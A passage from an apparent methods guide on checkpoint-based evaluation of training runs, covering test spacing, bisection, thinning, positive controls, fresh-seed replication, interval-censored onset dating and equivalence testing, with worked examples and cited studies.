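Averaging the weights of two neighbouring checkpoints is not a substitute for replay. *Mode Dynamics* tests a Pythia model at weights on the straight line between public checkpoints, and states that these interpolated weights are not recovered training checkpoints. Tests along such a line would have completely missed the stability gap in Kamath and colleagues' experiments.

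### Where to put the tests

The spacing between tests should be half the length of the shortest effect that matters, so that at least two tests fall inside it. If the spacing equals the full length, perhaps only one will. For a 10-step effect, half the length is 5 steps, which requires 11 tests per condition from step 0 to step 50.

When the researcher doesn't know where in a long run the changes will come, it makes sense to combine even and logarithmic spacing, as Carroll and colleagues did for their 2,203 checkpoints. In the logarithmic series, each step number is a constant multiple of the one before:

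Step number of point j = 150,000^(j/999), rounded down, for j = 0 to 999

Each point in this series comes about 1.2% later than the one before, so the series includes every step up to about step 80, one every 12 steps near step 1,000, and one every 100 steps near step 8,300. After that, the evenly spaced series, which has a checkpoint every 100 steps, is denser.

Both the even and the logarithmic series are useful. Models with two and four training tasks did best on unfamiliar tasks at about steps 20 and 40, which fall within a single interval of the even series. Models with 182 and 256 tasks did best at about steps 24,900 and 29,700, where points in the logarithmic series are at least 300 steps apart, so the even series gives their timing more precisely.

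Carroll and colleagues found that the logarithmic series alone gave much the same picture of the models' overall development as the full set, and they suggest it may be enough to show the main features. That is reasonable for broad trends, but the series could miss a brief change late in training because its points are about 1,200 steps apart by step 100,000.

Testing soon after a change also helps because random variation builds up as training continues. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* continued training from each checkpoint three times with different random choices, then split the variation in the models' responses into a part due to the checkpoint and a part due to those choices. The random choices accounted for 7% of the variation after 500 steps, 41% after 1,000 and 47% after 2,000. This added noise can cause a late test to miss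 a difference that still exists.

### Searching by halves

If a behaviour appears once and stays, a researcher can date it with very few tests. The method, called bisection, is to test the midpoint of the interval, keep the half in which the change must lie, and repeat. Each test halves the interval, so the number needed is:

Tests needed ≈ log₂(length of the interval in steps)

For 1,000 steps, this comes to about ten tests.

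In the example, the researcher first tests both models at step 25. A scores 100% and B scores 0%, so this first pair of tests shows that the conditions differ. The researcher then looks for A's onset by testing it at steps 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14, and finds that its score passes 50% between steps 14 and 15. Tests of B at steps 37, 43, 40 and 41 show that it passes 50% between steps 40 and 41. The search takes 11 tests, compared with 98 for testing both models at every step between 0 and 50.

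Bisection reduces the number of tests but not the amount of training, because a replay still has to run every step. The researcher also needs a saved copy of the model at any step the search might visit. For a model with 7 billion parameters, saving every step of a 50-step interval would take about 700 gigabytes. A 1,000-step interval would take 14 terabytes, so it may be more practical to save every twentieth step first, then replay a shorter stretch with more frequent saves once the search has narrowed.

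Bisection fails for transient effects. If a score is 100% at both ends of an interval, the endpoints show no change to search for, even if the score fell to zero in the middle. Bisection can also find the wrong onset. Suppose a model learns a behaviour at step 12, loses it at step 20 and learns it again at step 38. The score is 0% at steps 25 and 37, so the search moves to later steps and finds only the second onset.

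Noise causes a similar problem, since one wrong reading sends the search into the wrong half and keeps every later test there. If each of ten tests had a 5% chance of being wrong, the search would take a wrong turn about 40% of the time. Most errors happen when the score is near the threshold, so it is worth asking the model more questions at those steps. Bisection is best for dating a change precisely after evenly spaced tests have shown that there is only one change.

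### Thin out the dense record

Once researchers have closely spaced results, they can easily check whether the original schedule explains the original null. They do this by thinning, which means discarding some of the tests and repeating the analysis with the rest.

Suppose the researcher has tested both models every 5 steps up to step 100. Keeping every tenth test leaves one every 50 steps, and the first test kept can be at step 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 45, which gives ten possible schedules. The scores differ from step 15 to step 40, so the six schedules that start in that range show a difference. The four that start at step 0, 5, 10 or 45 show matching scores throughout and reproduce the original null. Testing every 50 steps is therefore enough to explain that null.

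The thinned record at steps 0, 50 and 100 should also reproduce the original scores. If it doesn't, something besides the spacing has changed, such as the questions, the scoring or the model.

*Loss Knows Best* used thinning to find out how many checkpoints it needed to detect annotation errors in surgical videos. The researchers saved a model after each of 200 passes through the training videos. They planted two kinds of error in the annotations of other videos, wrong labels and phases of the operation in the wrong order. These are the detection scores, where 50 is guesswork:

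| Checkpoints used | Number | Errors in order | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 78.5 | 92.0 |
| Every 2nd | 100 | 70.8 | 89.1 |
| Every 2nd in the first quarter, then every 5th | 55 | 69.7 | 88.5 |
| Every 5th | 40 | 62.4 | 87.0 |
| Every 10th | 20 | 52.3 | 85.7 |
| Last only | 1 | 44.6 | 81.8 |

The method could hardly detect ordering errors when it used only every tenth checkpoint, though it still found most of the wrong labels. Someone who tried only this sparse version might have concluded that training carries no sign of ordering errors. The researchers knew the errors were there because they had planted them. Results on five sets of cooking videos were similar, with scores from 57.3 to 70.2 using all the checkpoints and from 42.9 to 55.5 using every tenth.

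The uneven schedule used only 55 checkpoints but came within about a point of the result from 100, probably because much of the useful signal was in the early part of training.

The sparse schedules may have missed brief events, but noise could also explain the decline, because the method averages the loss over checkpoints and an average of 20 readings is noisier than an average of 200. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have compared 20 checkpoints spread across training with 20 consecutive ones. They could also have varied the starting point, since there are ten ways to keep every tenth checkpoint. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones.

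Thinning can show which conclusions depend on the spacing. In *Mode Dynamics*, the main directions of weight change were quite different at 100-step and 1,000-step spacing, but the average number of directions needed to account for 90% of the effect on the model's outputs fell only from 3.0 to 2.0. In every run and at every spacing, the five leading directions reproduced at least 96.8% of the variation in the combined effect. The claim that a few directions account for most of the effect therefore holds up well, but claims about any particular direction need much more caution.

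Developmental psychologists have the same problem with infants. Gampe, Keitel and Daum (2015), in *Intra-individual variability and continuity of action and perception measures in infants*, tested babies at 7, 8, 9 and 12 months on reaching across the body and on how they perceived such reaches. Earlier research had found steady improvement in group averages, but the individual babies' skills changed unevenly. These changes affected how closely action and perception seemed related at each age, and which seemed to drive the other.

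In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008), Adolph, Robinson and colleagues took daily records of 32 motor skills from the first 18 months of life and thinned them by removing days, to imitate observations 2 to 31 days apart. In the daily records, many skills came and went before they became stable. With sparser observations, the same skills seemed to appear in a single step, and the estimated ages of onset became less accurate. The pattern of development was badly distorted once observations were more than a week apart.

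Thinning shows only what a sparse schedule loses compared with the dense one, which may itself be too sparse. A simple check is to drop every second test. If the answer barely changes, closer spacing probably wouldn't change it much either, except for effects too brief for either schedule to catch. If the answer changes a lot, the researcher should replay the interval with more closely spaced tests. By this standard, 200 checkpoints may have been too few for errors in order, because dropping half of them lowered the score by 7.7 points.

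### Show that the test could have found something

If the scores still match after closer testing, the researcher needs a positive control before drawing a conclusion. In the example, this could be a third condition already known to delay the behaviour by about 10 steps, the smallest difference that matters. Shifting A's recorded scores by 10 steps would be easier, but it would check only the analysis, not whether the test questions can reveal a real delay.

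A series of controls of different strengths is better still, because it shows how strong an effect must be for the measurement to detect it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* measured 15 properties of each checkpoint, such as statistics of its weights and gradients, to match checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike to the same change in training. The measurements seemed to improve the matches by 16.1%. But in 30% of placebo trials, which shuffled part of the measurements between runs, the improvement was at least as large.

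To see whether the comparison could have detected a real benefit, the study added an artificial signal to the measurements at increasing strengths. About 20% of placebo trials still did as well as the real comparison at a strength of 0.5, but fewer than 2% did at a strength of 1. On a common scale, the weakest artificial signal that the study could reliably detect measured 0.710, while the signal in the real data measured 0.092.

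The null is therefore good evidence against a signal of 0.710 or more, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. It also applies only to signals like those the study added, which had a simple linear relationship to the outcome. Reporting this threshold is much more useful than reporting only that the result wasn't significant, because readers can see how large an effect the study would have missed.

### Confirm it on fresh seeds

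A replay covers only one run of each condition, so it can't show whether the 26-step gap came from the conditions or from the seeds. Training more pairs of models takes little compute in the example, because the suspect interval comes at the start. Ten new pairs need 20 runs of 50 steps each, or 1,000 steps in total.

Repeating a change that comes late in training takes much more compute than repeating an early one, because each new run has to get that far first. Starting several runs from one late checkpoint, each with a different data order, takes less compute. This shows whether the effect depends on the order of the data after the checkpoint, but not whether it depends on what the model had learned before it.

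Before training new pairs of runs, the researcher should fix the test schedule, the rule for dating an effect's onset and the comparison to make. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* used five pairs of runs to develop its methods and ten new pairs to confirm its finding that checkpoints respond to a disturbance in a repeatable way. The two runs in each pair started from the same weights, saw the same data in the same order and differed in only one setting, so the study counted the 20 confirmation runs as ten observations. Its later findings drew on all 15 pairs, including those used to design the analysis, so it presents them as less certain.

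Matching the runs this way removes some of the variation between seeds. If conditions A and B use different datasets, the researcher can't give both models the same data but can still start them from the same weights.

### Date each change from both sides

Each onset is interval-censored, so the researcher should record both the last test below the threshold and the first test above it, then work out the smallest and largest gap they allow:

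Smallest gap = B's last test below the threshold − A's first test above it

Largest gap = B's first test above the threshold − A's last test below it

For the example, with a threshold of 50%:

| Steps between tests | A's onset | B's onset | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| 5 | 10 to 15 | 40 to 45 | 25 to 35 |
| 1 | 14 to 15 | 40 to 41 | 25 to 27 |

A negative gap would mean that B came first.

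Researchers often simplify the analysis by dating each onset at the middle of its interval. With tests every 50 steps, this would put every onset in the first interval at step 25. If all the onsets fell in that interval, ten pairs of runs would have an average gap of zero and a standard error of zero, which would look like overwhelming evidence that the conditions are the same.

A proper interval-censored analysis avoids this. Let F(t) be the probability that a run's onset comes by step t. A run whose score crosses the threshold between tests at steps L and R then contributes:

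Probability of the observation = F(R) − F(L)

A run that never crosses the threshold contributes 1 − F(last test), which allows for the behaviour appearing after the run ends. The researcher multiplies the contributions of all the runs and finds the distribution of onset times, F, that makes the product largest.

Suppose onsets under one condition vary around their average with a standard deviation of 4 steps. Whether the average is step 15 or step 38, there is more than a 99% chance of a crossing between steps 0 and 50, so testing only at those two steps can't distinguish between the averages. A crossing between steps 10 and 15, which finer tests could detect, has a 39% chance if the average is 15 but less than one chance in 100 million if it is 38.

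Tests need only be close enough together that the dating error is small compared with the variation between seeds. If onsets fall at random within the intervals, dating each at the midpoint gives the gap between two onsets an error with a standard deviation of about 0.41 × D, where D is the spacing between tests. With tests every 5 steps, this is about 2 steps. If the gap itself has a standard deviation of 6 steps across pairs of seeds, the combined standard deviation is about 6.3 steps. Testing at every step would hardly reduce this, so the effort would be better spent on more seeds.

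### How large a difference can be ruled out?

Suppose ten fresh pairs of A and B have an average gap of 26 steps, with a standard deviation of 6. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to 30 steps, so the difference in timing is real.

Suppose a researcher compares two other conditions and finds an average gap of 2 steps. An ordinary significance test shows only whether the data rule out a gap of zero.

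An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every gap large enough to matter. If gaps of 10 steps or more in either direction matter, the researcher tests whether the gap is significantly less than 10 and whether it is significantly more than −10, each at the 5% level. Both results are significant if the gap's 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and 10.

With a standard deviation of 6 steps, the result depends on the number of pairs:

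| Pairs of runs | Average gap | 90% confidence interval | Gap of 10 steps ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 steps | −8.1 to 12.1 | No |
| 10 | 2 steps | −1.5 to 5.5 | Yes |

Neither result differs significantly from zero, but only the second is good evidence that the conditions have similar timing. The researcher must choose the limit before seeing the data, because almost any null would pass if they could widen the limit afterwards.

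The same method works for scores. To show that two models didn't differ by more than 10 percentage points at any test, a researcher needs the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie between −10 and 10 points at every test. The researcher doesn't need to correct for making many comparisons, because each added test makes equivalence harder to claim. If the true gap at some test is 10 points or more, the interval at that test has at most a 5% chance of falling within the limits, so the chance that every interval does is also at most 5%.

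A claim of no effect needs a limit on duration as well as size, because tests every 5 steps can miss an effect that lasts only 3 steps. A complete statement of a null result would be something like "Any difference of 10 points or more lasted fewer than 5 steps."

### What each result allows a researcher to claim

In the example, closer testing would show a difference in timing only. A lasting difference should have shown up in the coarse tests as well. If one appears only on re-measurement, the earlier test was probably too noisy or had reached its ceiling or floor, and running that test more often wouldn't have helped.

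The claims in this table assume that the first three results have held up on fresh seeds:

| Result of closer testing | What the researcher can claim | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting difference | The conditions produce different models, and the earlier null was wrong | That more frequent testing alone would have found it |
| Difference in timing only | One condition produces the behaviour earlier, by a stated range of steps | That the finished models differ |
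| Transient difference | The models behave differently for part of training | That the difference has any effect on the finished models |
| Still flat, with a working control | Any difference is probably smaller or briefer than the stated limits | That there is no difference at all |
| Still flat, without a working control | This test found no difference | That the conditions are similar, since the test might have missed even a large effect |
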